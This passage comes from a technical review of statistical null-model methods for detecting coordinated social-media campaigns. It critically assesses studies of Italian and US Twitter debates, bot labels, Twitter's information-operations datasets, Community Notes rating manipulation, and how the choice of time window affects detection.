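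However, that version cannot detect coordination between accounts that only attack. Suppose two such accounts have 30 target posts in common. The null model gives both a probability of zero of reacting positively, so under the model they are certain to agree on all 30 posts, and their observed agreement is not statistically significant. To detect such a pair, the analyst can return to the free-topology model and count only the posts that both accounts attacked. If the model gives i and j probabilities a_i and a_j of attacking a post, both attack it with probability a_i a_j, and the rest of the test is the same as for unsigned overlap.

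### Combining direction, weight and sign

Online harassment has a direction, a sign and a number of repetitions, but no published maximum-entropy model appears to include all three. Hao and Kovács mention directed and weighted networks as a possible extension of their model. The closest existing method may be in *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011). It rewires a network while preserving each node's numbers of positive and negative links, then reassigns the original weights so that positive and negative strengths stay close to their observed values. The method samples random networks, so it has no formula for a link's p-value.

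The combined model is easy to derive from the weighted one, although the version derived here still needs testing on real data. Let n⁺ be the number of times account i supported account j, and n⁻ the number of times i attacked j. The constraints are four strengths per account: support given, hostility given, support received and hostility received. With one multiplier for each constraint,

H = Σ [(α_i + γ_j) n⁺ + (β_i + δ_j) n⁻],

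where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The exponential of this sum splits into a factor for each pair and each sign. With q⁺ = exp(−α_i − γ_j) and q⁻ = exp(−β_i − δ_j), both below 1,

P(n⁺, n⁻) = (1 − q⁺)(q⁺)^n⁺ × (1 − q⁻)(q⁻)^n⁻.

The constraints on support do not involve hostility, so each pair has two independent geometric counts, one of supportive interactions and one of hostile ones. The analyst can fit the ordinary weighted model to each type of interaction separately. The model can represent Ana reposting Ben nine times and attacking him once, without assigning the pair a single sign.

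Suppose the signed model predicts that Ana will support Ben twice and attack him 0.25 times on average, so that q⁺ = 2/3 and q⁻ = 0.2. She actually reposted him once and sent him six hostile replies. In an unsigned geometric model with a mean of 2.25 interactions, the probability of seven or more is about 0.08, which is unremarkable. In the signed model, the probability of six or more attacks is 0.2^6, or about 0.00006. Whether this is still significant after correction for multiple testing depends on the size of the network, and the signed model needs two tests for each ordered pair instead of one.

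The combined model shares the strength-only weighted model's main fault of spreading each account's activity over too many partners, so someone who argues at length with a few people would look suspicious. Adding the four signed degrees fixes this and brings the model to eight parameters per account.

Treating the two counts as independent is another simplification. *Random signed measures* (2024) makes a similar assumption about positive and negative links, and acknowledges that this limits the model's use on real data. A regular in Ben's comment threads might often praise him and often berate him. A test that combined the two p-values would count this person's heavy use of the threads twice, so it is safer to test support and hostility separately.

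### Coordinated rating on Community Notes

Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, looks like a natural application. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not, and an algorithm publishes those that win approval from people who usually disagree. The ratings form a signed network of accounts and notes, so researchers don't need a stance classifier.

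*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters who marked helpful notes as unhelpful only if the notes belonged to a targeted category. Once these raters made up more than about 20% of all raters, the share of targeted notes that the Community Notes algorithm published fell from around 20% to around 1%, while other notes were largely unaffected. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites further work showing that well-placed accounts can manipulate the algorithm by feigning agreement across party lines.

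These studies show that an attack could work, but they don't show that anyone has detected one. No published study seems to have applied a signed null model to coordinated rating, on Community Notes or elsewhere, so the method's error rates for this task are unknown.

The signed projection would probably produce false alarms. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) describes US research in which raters' partisanship strongly predicted their ratings. Two strangers who support the same party may therefore agree far more often than expected from each rater's and each note's share of positive ratings, and the projection would link them.

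It could also miss a careful group. Suppose two raters have 100 notes in common, secretly coordinate on ten, and rate the other 90 independently. If the null model gives them a 0.5 probability of agreeing on each note, they will agree on about 55, which is one standard deviation above the expected 50. Testing only the ten notes would give a p-value of 0.5^10, or about 0.001, but investigators would need to know in advance which ten to test. Even then, the result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction across thousands of raters.

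## What the method found in debates on Twitter

Most applications of these models to live debates use unsigned repost data from Twitter. Most also come from overlapping teams in Italy that include Fabio Saracco, first author of the work on validated projections. None of the studies had a list of accounts known to belong to a campaign, so they can describe how a debate is organised but can't measure how often the method correctly identifies coordination.

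### The 2018 Italian election

Becatti and colleagues collected about a million posts from 28 January to 19 March 2018, a period that included the general election of 4 March. To see who spread whose posts, they first had to work out which political camp each account belonged to. Later studies adopted their procedure with small changes. It relies on the accounts that Twitter had verified, mostly those of politicians, journalists, media and celebrities:

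1. Use the BiCM to link verified accounts that share unexpectedly many unverified contacts, counting reposts in either direction.
2. Run a clustering algorithm on the validated links. The usual choice, Louvain, looks for the division with the highest modularity. Its result depends on the order in which it processes the accounts, so researchers run it many times and keep the best division.
3. Name each community after the people and organisations in it.
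4. Spread the names through the repost network. Each unverified account takes the label most common among the accounts it reposts or that repost it, and the process repeats until the labels settle.

Becatti and colleagues used a simpler version of the last step, based only on each account's verified contacts. *Beyond Direct Retweets*, published in May 2026, gives the numbers at each stage for the Italian COVID-19 debate. Of 2,581 verified accounts, only 973 had a validated link. These formed 77 communities, whose labels then spread to 308,243 accounts, an average of more than 300 for each of the 973.

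In the election data, the procedure produced four large communities: the Five Star Movement (M5S), the right, the centre-left and the news media. *Analysing Twitter Semantic Networks* (2020) also found that communities matched the alliances in that election. The communities also seem to follow political changes. In early 2019, when M5S governed with the right-wing party Lega, the accounts of both parties fell into one community in a debate on migration. By spring 2020, M5S was governing with the centre-left and had its own community in the COVID-19 debate. This is good evidence that shared audiences reflect political alignment, although the researchers labelled the communities after seeing who was in them.

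It is less clear how closed the communities are. *Beyond Direct Retweets* reports that 76% of reposts in the COVID-19 debate stayed within a community. But an account's community label depends on the accounts it exchanges reposts with, so the labelling method is partly responsible for the high figure. About 48% of the accounts reposted only one other account, and for most of these that single link decides the label.

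Becatti and colleagues then used the BiDCM to find pairs in which one account had reposted more of the other's posts than expected. The right-wing alliance split into two clusters, one around Silvio Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, which lay closer to the centre-left, and one around Matteo Salvini and Lega, which lay closer to M5S. Lega and M5S were not allies in the election but later formed a government together, and the team suggests that their supporters' behaviour on Twitter already showed common interests.

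The result is striking, but it comes from a single case. The closeness appears in a drawing of the network, and the team did not test it against a null model. The data also run until 15 days after the vote, so some of the reposts may be reactions to its outcome. Many of the validated links probably come from people who regularly repost a favourite politician or newspaper, rather than from coordination. In the M5S community, for example, the most central accounts belonged to the newspaper *Il Fatto Quotidiano* and its journalists.

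### Bots and "bot squads"

*The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter* applied the same approach to 1,082,029 posts about migration from North Africa to Italy, collected in January and February 2019. A classifier labelled 9,396 of the 127,275 accounts as bots, which is 7.4% (the paper says almost 7%). After the BiDCM test, 14,883 accounts had a validated link, and about 2.5% of these were bots.

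About 12% of the accounts labelled genuine passed the test, compared with about 4% of those labelled bots, so most of the supposed bots did not repost any one author unexpectedly often. The paper's conclusion that few bots significantly affected the discussion goes further than the test supports, because the test, like the disparity filter, can miss large numbers of accounts that each repost a politician only once or twice. The lower pass rate among supposed bots may also reflect low activity. The classifier uses profile details such as the numbers of posts and followers, so it may tend to flag little-used accounts, and an account with few reposts has little chance of passing the test.

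Classifier errors make both percentages uncertain. The classifier was trained on fake accounts bought from three online sellers, which were not necessarily automated, and on genuine accounts vetted by analysts. It classified more than 95% of this training data correctly. If it was wrong about 5% of accounts of each kind in the migration debate, about two-thirds of the 9,396 accounts it labelled as bots would be genuine. In the validated network, mislabelling 2.5% of genuine accounts would be enough to account for all the bot labels.

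A "bot squad", in the paper's terms, is a group of bots that repost two or more of the same human accounts unexpectedly often. The largest squad had 22 bots, shared by 22 human accounts. Nine of these humans were among the ten strongest "hubs", meaning accounts whose reposters also repost other strong hubs. Salvini, then interior minister, was the strongest hub, and the top 20 hubs all belonged to the community of the governing parties and the right.

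The hub score favours close-knit groups over wide reach. A charity that helped migrants had 1,104 validated reposters, the fifth-highest number, but ranked only 452nd by hub score. The ranking shows that the right had a dense network of mutual supporters, not that its accounts reached the most people.

The paper also reports that the strongest hubs had more bots among their reposters than expected, but its table shows this for only two of the top 20. Salvini had about 80 bots among 3,473 validated reposters, compared with about 76 expected from the network average. Giorgia Meloni, the leader of another right-wing party, had about 42, compared with an expected 29. The other 18 were below average, each with fewer than ten bots, and five had none.

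The paper also does not test whether it is surprising for politicians to share bots. The BiDCM test applies to one author and one reposter at a time. A person or program that often reposts Salvini is likely to repost Meloni too. Showing that the bots were acting as a squad would require comparing them with equally active human supporters of the same politicians. Because the test also does not discount an author's popularity, links to famous politicians are easier to validate. The 22 shared bots are reasonable candidates for investigation, but they could be keen supporters whom the classifier mislabelled.

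Bot labels can also miss accounts that behave alike. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025) found 1,366 accounts in India that each shared at least ten duplicated posts with another account. Only three of them carried a bot label, while 86 were verified. The study used a fixed cut-off instead of a null model, so some of the copying may be organic.

### One COVID-19 debate, three studies

Three studies used nearly the same 4.5 million Italian posts about COVID-19 from early 2020. *Flow of online misinformation during the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic* found four main communities and subdivided them. *Bow-Tie Structures of Twitter Discursive Communities* (Mattei, Pratelli and colleagues, 2022) used six, and *Beyond Direct Retweets* kept the ten largest of the 77 it found. The number of communities depends partly on the algorithm and its settings. This is also true of debates on migration, where the bot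 squad study found three big communities and *Networked partisanship and framing* (2021) found five.

*Flow of online misinformation* examined which news sites each community shared. NewsGuard, a company that rates sites for credibility and transparency, had rated 100 of the 153 most-shared sites, and three members of the team rated the rest. Among accounts with validated repost links, 22.1% of the web links shared by the right and centre-right community led to sites rated unreliable, compared with 3.1% for M5S and below 1% for the other two political communities. The right and centre-right community also shared the most web links overall, so it accounted for about 96% of the unreliable ones from political communities.

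The raters agreed only moderately, and all the right's unreliable links led to 20 sites, so changing the ratings of a few large sites could change the totals considerably. Even so, rating errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The finding concerns misinformation, which people can spread without coordinating. Accounts on the right that linked to unreliable sites did so in an average of 32 posts each, about six times the M5S figure. The data are not enough to tell whether these accounts were enthusiasts or organised amplifiers.

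Mattei and colleagues studied how posts travel inside a community. The core consists of accounts that can all reach one another through chains of reposts. An "in" sector, often politicians and newspapers, supplies posts to the core but reposts nothing from it. An "out" sector reposts material from the core, but the core reposts nothing from the out sector. Together, the three sectors form a shape like a bow tie. The team examined 31 communities in eight datasets, on subjects including elections, migration and COVID-19. The out sector was the largest in 21 of them. In conversations about the Euro 2020 football championship, the bow tie was weak or absent.

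The team generated 1,000 random networks from the directed configuration model to test whether ordinary differences in activity and popularity could produce this shape. In the Italian COVID-19 data, the core was larger than expected in most communities, and fewer accounts than expected fell outside the bow tie in five of the six. The size of the out sector was unusual in only one community. In the others, the accounts' degrees were enough to explain it, since most accounts repost others but are never reposted themselves.

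This weakens part of the paper's interpretation, because a large out sector needs no special explanation. Mattei and colleagues argue that such a sector exposes many people to unreliable posts from the core and so feeds an "infodemic", an excess of information in which good sources are hard to find. Those people may well be exposed, but the oversized core is more informative. Friends reposting each other could explain some of its excess size, because the null model ignores mutual reposting and accounts that repost each other can always reach each other. The right-wing community had the densest core, which would fit either committed supporters or an organised campaign.

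*Beyond Direct Retweets* looked at longer chains by simulating random walks. Each walk starts at a randomly chosen account and takes up to three steps, each to an account that the current one reposted. The walk is more likely to move to accounts that are reposted more often. It may stop early at an account that receives more reposts than it makes. For example, if others reposted Ben ten times and he made four reposts, the walk stops at Ben with probability 0.6.

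Longer walks were more likely to end in a different community. Compared with direct reposts, these walks ended more often among accounts focused on digital policy and debunking, or among public institutions, and less often among sports and entertainment accounts. Some drift between communities is expected, however, because if 76% of reposts stay within a community and each step is independent, only about 44% of three-step chains never leave it.

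The simulated walks describe possible routes for attention. They do not record how posts were passed on, because Twitter's data leave out any accounts between the author and the reposter. A path from Ana to Ben to Carla may even combine reposts of unrelated posts. The study did not compare the paths with a null model, and suggests the enhanced configuration model for future work. Its results are not evidence that accounts relayed posts by arrangement.

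### Echo chambers or coordination?

For *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers*, Pratelli, Saracco and Petrocchi (2023) collected about 1.87 million posts by 136,000 accounts from the Italian debate on COVID-19 vaccination in September 2021. Besides finding communities from shared audiences, they used the BiCM to connect accounts that had shared unexpectedly many of the same web links. This test could also be used to look for coordination.

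Of the roughly 33,000 accounts that had shared a web link, only 566 passed this test. The team counted accounts as part of an echo chamber if they shared the same news, belonged to the same audience-based community and were connected by reposts. This left 473 accounts, or 0.35% of all accounts, all in the right-wing community. They were involved in about 288,000 reposts, roughly a third of that community's reposts. (The paper's abstract gives the share as nearly a third of all reposts in the dataset, but the counts match a third of the community's reposts.) About 38% of the web links they shared led to untrustworthy news sites, compared with 13% for other accounts.

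This pattern could come from either an echo chamber of people with strong opinions or a coordinated campaign. In both, accounts would share the same web links, repost one another and produce far more reposts than expected for a group of their size. Nearly two years later, the team looked again at the ten most-followed accounts in one chamber. Eight still opposed vaccines, and Twitter had suspended one. This suggests lasting conviction, but accounts in a long-running campaign would also keep opposing vaccines. The team did not investigate who ran the accounts, so the study cannot establish whether the activity was coordinated.

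### Swing states and bots in the United States

In *Swinging in the States* (2023), Pratelli, Saracco and colleagues studied posts from the week before the 2020 US presidential election. Each post named Donald Trump or Joe Biden together with one of four swing states, which either party might win, or one of four safe states. The team used the BiCM only to identify political communities, so that they could discard accounts outside them.

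Of the remaining 3.3 million posts, 88% mentioned swing states, although these had only 66% of the eight states' population. In posts about swing states, 23.5% of web links led to untrustworthy news sites, compared with 18.3% for safe states. But Washington accounted for 85% of the safe-state posts, and the search terms would also have matched posts about the capital city or the *Washington Post*, so the comparison may partly be between swing states and national politics.

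The paper also reports that bots posted or reposted 74% of the untrustworthy web links about swing states, counting only links from accounts it classed as either bots or humans. It classed the tenth of accounts with the highest scores from a bot detector, BotometerLite, as bots and the tenth with the lowest scores as humans, which left out most of the data. By the paper's own counts, the supposed bots shared about 14,000 of the roughly 83,000 links of this kind in the full data, or 17%.

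Any dataset would contain bots under this definition, because it labels the highest-scoring tenth of accounts as bots. The cut-off here was a score of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is not a probability. About 29% of the web links from the top tenth were untrustworthy, compared with 21% from the bottom tenth. This modest difference helps describe accounts with bot-like profiles, but it does not show that they were automated or worked together.

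### Finding communities after paid verification

These studies all used data from before 2023. At that time, a verified badge meant that Twitter had checked who was behind an account. The echo chamber study limits its remarks about verified accounts to the "pre-Musk era", before Elon Musk bought the company. In 2023 Twitter withdrew the old badges and made verification mainly a paid subscription.

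The BiCM works for any two sets of accounts, but on newer data the badge no longer separates public figures from their audience, because ordinary subscribers join the verified side and public figures who do not pay leave it. Analysts also cannot rely on the badge to confirm that an account belongs to the politician it names. A campaign could create its own community by buying badges for several accounts and having its amplifiers repost all of them. Those accounts would then share an unexpectedly large audience, gain validated links and pass their label on to others.

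For platforms without verified accounts, Pratelli, Saracco and Petrocchi suggest using accounts that are especially active in creating content instead. Analysts could also choose the most-reposted accounts, but coordinated amplification can put an account on that list. A hand-compiled list of public figures would be harder to manipulate, but it would take more work and leave more room for the analyst's own judgement.

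Communities can also be identified without such reference accounts. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) ran the Louvain algorithm directly on the platform's repost network. It found 14,381 communities, with 87% of users in the largest five, and the researchers read posts from 30 accounts in each of those five to see what the community discussed. This approach needs no badges, but because it omits the test for shared audiences, links that activity and popularity would explain still affect the communities it finds.

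## How well the method picks out known information operations

Twitter's archive of information operations allows a firmer test than the live debates because it lists the accounts behind dozens of campaigns that the platform took down between 2018 and 2021, along with their posts. It has no comparison group of ordinary users, so researchers have to choose their own, and that choice strongly affects the scores.

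### Filtering Twitter's released operations

For comparison, De Clerck and colleagues used outside accounts whose posts the campaign accounts had reposted or replied to. They tried to download each of these posts and added its author to the network. They then tested reposts and replies with the BiDCM and shared hashtags with the BiCM, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a level of 0.05.

For an operation in Honduras, the hashtag network began with 14,806 accounts and 4.2 million links, of which 256,000 passed the test. Keeping only those links shrank the largest component, the biggest group of accounts joined by chains of links, from 94.9% to 20.5% of all accounts. The share of campaign accounts in it rose from 19.9% to 77.7%. It kept about 2,360 of its 2,800 campaign accounts but only about 680 of its 11,250 ordinary ones.

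To score each network, the team counted every account that still had a validated link as a predicted campaign member. They compared these predictions with Twitter's labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FN are the numbers of campaign accounts that the method flagged and missed, while TN and FP are the numbers of ordinary accounts that it correctly left unflagged and wrongly flagged. The coefficient is 1 if every prediction is right, 0 if predictions and labels are unrelated, and −1 if every prediction is wrong. It is more informative than accuracy when campaign accounts are rare. If they make up 1% of the data, a method that labels every account ordinary is right 99% of the time, but its coefficient is 0.

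If we predict that every account in the largest component belongs to the campaign, the coefficient for the Honduran hashtags rises from about 0.11 before filtering to about 0.76 afterwards. The published figure is lower, at 0.63, because the team also counted accounts in smaller components as campaign members, and most of those were evidently ordinary.

The scores for 16 operations varied widely:

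| Network | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 (China) | 0.83 | 0.97 (Serbia) |
| Replies | 0.11 (Thailand) | 0.72 | 0.89 (Cuba) |
| Hashtags | 0 (one Iranian and one Russian operation) | 0.29 | 0.66 (Indonesia) |

Honduras was one of the better cases for hashtags. In the Cuban network, filtering raised the campaign's share of the largest component from 1.3% to 9.5%, so about nine in ten accounts in that component were still ordinary. In the Chinese network, only 0.2% of the campaign accounts stayed in the largest component. The two operations that scored 0 had small networks in which no link was significant.

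### How the data shaped the scores

The repost scores are high largely because the data doesn't include what ordinary accounts reposted. Those accounts appear in the repost network only as authors, so a much simpler rule, that anyone who reposted something belongs to the campaign, would produce almost no false alarms. The null model wrongly flags an ordinary account only if some campaign account reposted it unusually often. A high score therefore shows that the campaign accounts had validated links and that few ordinary accounts were repeatedly reposted by any one of them, but not that the method can tell a campaign account from a keen supporter who reposts the same people.

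The hashtag data are also lopsided, because they include the full posting history of each campaign account but only those posts by outsiders that a campaign account had reposted or answered. A Honduran who used the campaign's hashtags every day might appear with a single post. The network has about 110 million pairs of accounts and 256,000 significant links, which made the effective cut-off a p-value of about 0.0001. An account with one or two visible hashtags can rarely have a p-value that low, even if it used many more in posts missing from the data.

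The scoring rule biases the results in the opposite direction. De Clerck and colleagues call it "rather harsh" because a politician whom the campaign promotes will probably keep validated links and count as a false alarm. They also found that very dominant accounts and missing hashtags can distort the results. How far these biases offset each other is unknown, so the coefficients can't be used to estimate how often the method would be right in an ordinary debate.

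### Labelled data with control accounts

A fairer test needs ordinary accounts chosen without regard to whether the campaign interacted with them. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2025) provide them in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, which covers 26 campaigns and includes more than 13 million posts by 303,000 control accounts. For each campaign, they searched for other accounts that had used any of the campaign's hashtags on the same date as the campaign. They then collected up to 100 of each account's posts from that date, including posts on other subjects.

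The control accounts only loosely match the campaign's topics and dates. In the median campaign, they used 31% of the campaign's hashtags and posted on 44% of the days when its accounts were active. A campaign account that never used hashtags may have no comparable control account. Popular hashtags also bring in very active accounts, some of which may belong to spammers who coordinate for other reasons. If a method correctly identified such a group as coordinated, its accounts would count as false positives.

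The campaign and control accounts still differ greatly in recorded activity. The 503 Cuban campaign accounts have about 9,500 posts each in the data, while their 30,099 control accounts have about 45 each. Seckin and colleagues warn about this difference and suggest selecting accounts that were active over similar periods.

### From pairs of accounts to a ranking

Silva and colleagues used nine of these datasets to test their null model on three modalities: reposts of the same post, hashtags and web links. The procedure has six steps:

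1. For each modality, keep accounts with at least ten relevant posts, then items that at least ten accounts used, then accounts that used at least ten of the remaining items.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts, with extra weight for rare items.
3. For each combination of activity levels, draw 100,000 pairs of artificial accounts. An artificial account makes as many choices as a real one and picks each item with a probability proportional to the item's popularity.
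4. Count the artificial pairs that are at least as similar as the real pair. If there are b of them, the p-value is (1 + b)/100,001. Pairs with no items in common get a p-value of 1.
5. Combine the pair's p-values for the three modalities, either by keeping the smallest or by multiplying them.
6. Combine the results for all of an account's partners into one score, and rank the accounts by it.

The model fixes each account's activity exactly (a hard constraint) and each item's popularity only on average (a soft constraint). It approximates the full shuffle, which would have required recalculating the rarity weights every time.

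The fourth step separates the two Cuban pairs with similarities near 0.74, giving p below 0.01 for the quieter pair and above 0.9 for the busier one. Silva and colleagues conclude that the quieter pair is probably coordinated and the busier pair is not. This goes further than the test allows, because shared interests could explain the quieter pair's similarity, and the busier pair could still be working together even though its hashtags provide no evidence of it.

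For the last step, Silva and colleagues tried scoring each account in four ways: by its most suspicious partner, by the product over all partners, by the number of partners with a combined value of at most 0.05, and by eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts whose partners are well connected. They paired each score with two ways of combining modalities, which made eight variants.

### Why the products are not p-values

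Multiplying p-values gives a small number even when nothing unusual has happened. If three independent p-values follow the null model, their product t has a probability of

t × [1 − ln t + (ln t)²/2]

of being that small or smaller. For t = 0.01 this is about 0.16, so a product of 0.01 is unremarkable. This formula could turn the product back into a p-value if the modalities were independent, but they are not. A single post can contain both a hashtag and a link, so two accounts that copy each other's posts will overlap in both.

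Multiplying over partners causes a bigger problem. The p-values for Ana's partners all depend on what Ana posted, and their number varies from account to account. Suppose she has 100 partners, each with an ordinary value of 0.5. Her score is 0.5^100, or about 10^−30. The smallest score one partner could give her is (10^−5)³ = 10^−15, so 100 ordinary partners make her look more suspicious than one extremely suspicious partner would.

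Busy accounts tend to have more partners, so activity can still affect an account's score even though the null model adjusts for it in each pair. Keeping only the smallest pair value does not produce a calibrated score either, because with 100 independent partners there is a 63% chance that at least one pair value falls below 0.01. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that neither the pair values nor the account scores are calibrated p-values, and they did not correct for multiple testing. The scores can rank accounts for investigation, but no score corresponds to a known rate of false alarms.

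### Results on nine operations

Silva and colleagues evaluated the rankings mainly by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen control account, with ties counting as half. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Multiplying the values across both modalities and partners gave the highest mean AUC, about 0.75. Keeping the smallest value at both steps gave a mean of about 0.63.

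| Operation | Campaign accounts tested | Control accounts tested | AUC, product at both steps | AUC, smallest at both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 | 104 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Cuba | 428 | 1,505 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Ecuador | 227 | 358 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| UAE | 2,822 | 450 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Iran 3 | 173 | 113 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| China 1 | 124 | 1,106 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Iran 4 | 227 | 283 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
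| Iran 1 | 313 | 416 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Iran 6 | 148 | 700 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

The mean combines two very different sets of results. Four operations have an AUC of 0.88 or more, while the Chinese operation and three of the four Iranian ones range from 0.34 to 0.67. In Iran 6, the control accounts usually looked more suspicious than the campaign accounts, and six of the eight variants did worse than a random ranking. The study does not establish why, but the campaign's accounts may have avoided sharing the same items, or the control accounts may include other tightly knit groups.

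The method scored perfectly on Venezuela 1, but that operation was unusual. Its accounts made almost a million posts but only 1,416 reposts and five replies, and they shared more than 1.6 million different links. Few ordinary users behave like this, so the score is weak evidence that the method would detect campaigns that imitate normal conversation.

Counting each account's partners with a combined value of at most 0.05 gave a mean AUC of about 0.74, almost as good as the product. In the Cuban data, this count had an AUC of 0.97, even though fewer than 1% of a sample of roughly 800,000 pairs with a hashtag in common had a p-value below 0.01. Chance alone would produce at least that many, so the data showed no overall surplus of very similar pairs. The suspicious pairs must have been concentrated among campaign accounts, either because those accounts were coordinating or because they had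 far more recorded activity and thus more partners.

Silva and colleagues compared only variants of their own method and left comparisons with other approaches for future work. The AUC therefore measures the whole procedure and cannot show how much the null model contributed. Ranking the same accounts by number of posts alone, or by cosine similarity without a null model, would help show this.

The filters also removed most of the accounts. About half of the 9,800 campaign accounts passed, compared with 3.5% of the 142,000 control accounts, leaving roughly 5,000 of each. The results therefore don't cover campaign accounts that were too inactive to test, and the roughly equal numbers of campaign and control accounts don't reflect a real debate.

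With an AUC of 0.75, a cut-off might catch roughly half of the campaign accounts and wrongly flag roughly 15% of the others. In a balanced sample, about 77% of the flagged accounts would then belong to the campaign. If only one account in a hundred belonged to the campaign, about 3% of the flagged accounts would.

### Other tests on the same campaigns

In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) ran a related test on all 26 campaigns. They shuffled each account-item network 1,000 times while preserving the degrees on both sides, and corrected the p-values with Benjamini–Hochberg. They scored each account by the largest number of modalities in which it had significant links with a single partner.

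With five modalities, the median AUC was only 0.56. Adding the app each post came from raised it to 0.64, and campaign accounts then scored significantly higher than control accounts in 16 of the 26 campaigns. These results are much weaker than those of Silva and colleagues, but the two are not directly comparable. Pote and colleagues included campaigns and accounts that the stricter filters would have excluded. Their score also takes only a few whole-number values, so many accounts are tied. And 1,000 shuffles are too few to measure the tiny p-values that the correction requires. Outside researchers can no longer get the improvement from app data because the platform has stopped providing it.

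Methods without a network null model have done better on some of the same operations. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026) trained a model on all accounts' posting times and gave high scores to accounts whose timing it predicted poorly. They then adjusted each score using a language model's assessment of the account's posts. The AUC was 0.93 for China 1, 0.86 for Iran 1 and 0.93 for the UAE. Silva and colleagues' best variant had AUCs of 0.67, 0.60 and 0.88, although on a different selection of accounts. Part of the advantage may come from how the datasets record posting times, since Iannucci and colleagues found signs of a sampling artefact when they applied timing tests to all 26 operations.

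Even an AUC of 0.93 can overstate how well the method works. Liu and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, and recall is the share of campaign accounts that the method flags. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and a random ranking scores about the campaign's share of all accounts. For China 1, that share was about 2% and the area was 0.57. This is far above chance, but it means many more false alarms than the AUC might suggest.

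### A Bayesian alternative

In *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024) tested their method with a more realistic share of campaign accounts, between 0.05% and 0.3% of all accounts. They collected posts on four topics by keyword, then added posts from known Chinese, Iranian and Russian operations that matched the same keywords.

Their method combines weak warning signs about an account, called flags, with the hashtags the account uses, instead of testing pairs. The five flags are an empty profile description, fewer than 100 posts, text duplicated across several accounts, an unusual posting app, and an average of more than 100 posts a day. The method picks the 40 hashtags whose users have flags at the most anomalous rates, allowing for the number of users behind each rate.

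A statistical model then divides the accounts into one large cluster, with rates of flags and hashtags close to the overall average, and a few small clusters whose rates can be very different. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an account belongs to each cluster. It multiplies the cluster's share of accounts by the probability of the account's flags and hashtags within that cluster, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The method needs no labels, but it relies on prior assumptions about how large and how unusual the clusters are.

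An empty profile and one hashtag are rarely enough to identify a campaign account. In the data on Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, 98% of the accounts in one campaign had an empty profile, compared with 21% of other accounts. The hashtag #xinjiang appeared in the posts of 93% of the campaign accounts and 12% of the others. If the two signs are independent within each group, the combination is (0.98/0.21) × (0.93/0.12), or about 36, times as common among campaign accounts as among others. But if only 0.3% of all accounts belong to the campaign, an account with both signs still has only about a 10% chance of belonging to it.

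Combining several flags and hashtags worked much better than using either kind of evidence alone, as the areas under the precision-recall curve show:

| Topic | Campaign share of accounts | Flags only | Hashtags only | Both | Both, trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | 0.30% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Hong Kong | 0.21% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| US presidential debates | 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
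| Black Lives Matter | 0.17% | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

The published version (2025) adds that the method beat two existing unsupervised methods on all four topics. But compared with training on labelled data, it did nearly as well on Xinjiang and only about a quarter as well on Black Lives Matter. The clusters also differed considerably between runs, so Smith and colleagues averaged over 20 or 40 runs per topic.

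These results are better evidence of usefulness in a real search than an AUC from a balanced sample, because ordinary accounts vastly outnumber the campaign. But the method depends on campaign accounts having recognisable flags. A well-disguised account with a full profile and a moderate posting rate would have few of them, though a null model could still detect that it shares more items with others than expected. Newcomers who join a protest and use its hashtags may have empty profiles and few posts, so the method could place them in a suspicious cluster even if they are not coordinating.

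Both kinds of evaluation also depend on Twitter's labels. Smith and colleagues assume that Twitter found every campaign account on each topic, so accounts detected in a campaign it missed count as false alarms. They suggest using the output of other detectors as additional flags. Validated links from a null model could provide such flags, but Smith and colleagues did not test this.

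## Adding time, and the limits of what can be detected

Tests based on shared items don't account for when the accounts acted. If Ana and Ben repost the same ten posts, the BiCM gives them the same p-value whether Ben reposts each one within seconds of Ana or a day later. Silva and colleagues list this as a limitation of their shuffle. Timing can be strong evidence of coordination, because a person or program that controls two accounts can easily make them act seconds apart, while two strangers would rarely do so ten times in a row.

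### Why a fixed window is arbitrary

Most studies account for time by linking two accounts only if they act on the same item within a fixed window, and their results depend largely on the length of that window. Suppose a post attracts reposts at a steady rate for 24 hours. Two people who repost it independently have a 1 in 4 chance of doing so in the same six-hour window, but only a 1 in 1,440 chance of doing so in the same one-minute window. The six-hour window therefore links many unrelated accounts, while the one-minute window misses a campaign whose members log in at different hours.

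In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) measured this effect on 14 of the labelled campaigns with control accounts. They tried seven window lengths from ten seconds to one day, linked accounts that had reposted the same post within a window, and ran the Louvain algorithm on each pair of consecutive windows. Longer windows produced many more communities. In the Ecuadorian data, the average rose from 2.3 with ten-second windows to 538 with one-day windows.

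No single window length suited every campaign. In two campaigns, more than 80% of even the short windows contained a community made up mostly of campaign accounts, but in the Armenian campaign and one of the Venezuelan ones, almost none did. Precision was usually highest with short windows and fell as longer windows drew in ordinary accounts. The team calculated precision only from windows with at least one community of mostly campaign accounts. An analyst without labels could not exclude the other windows, and so would get lower precision.

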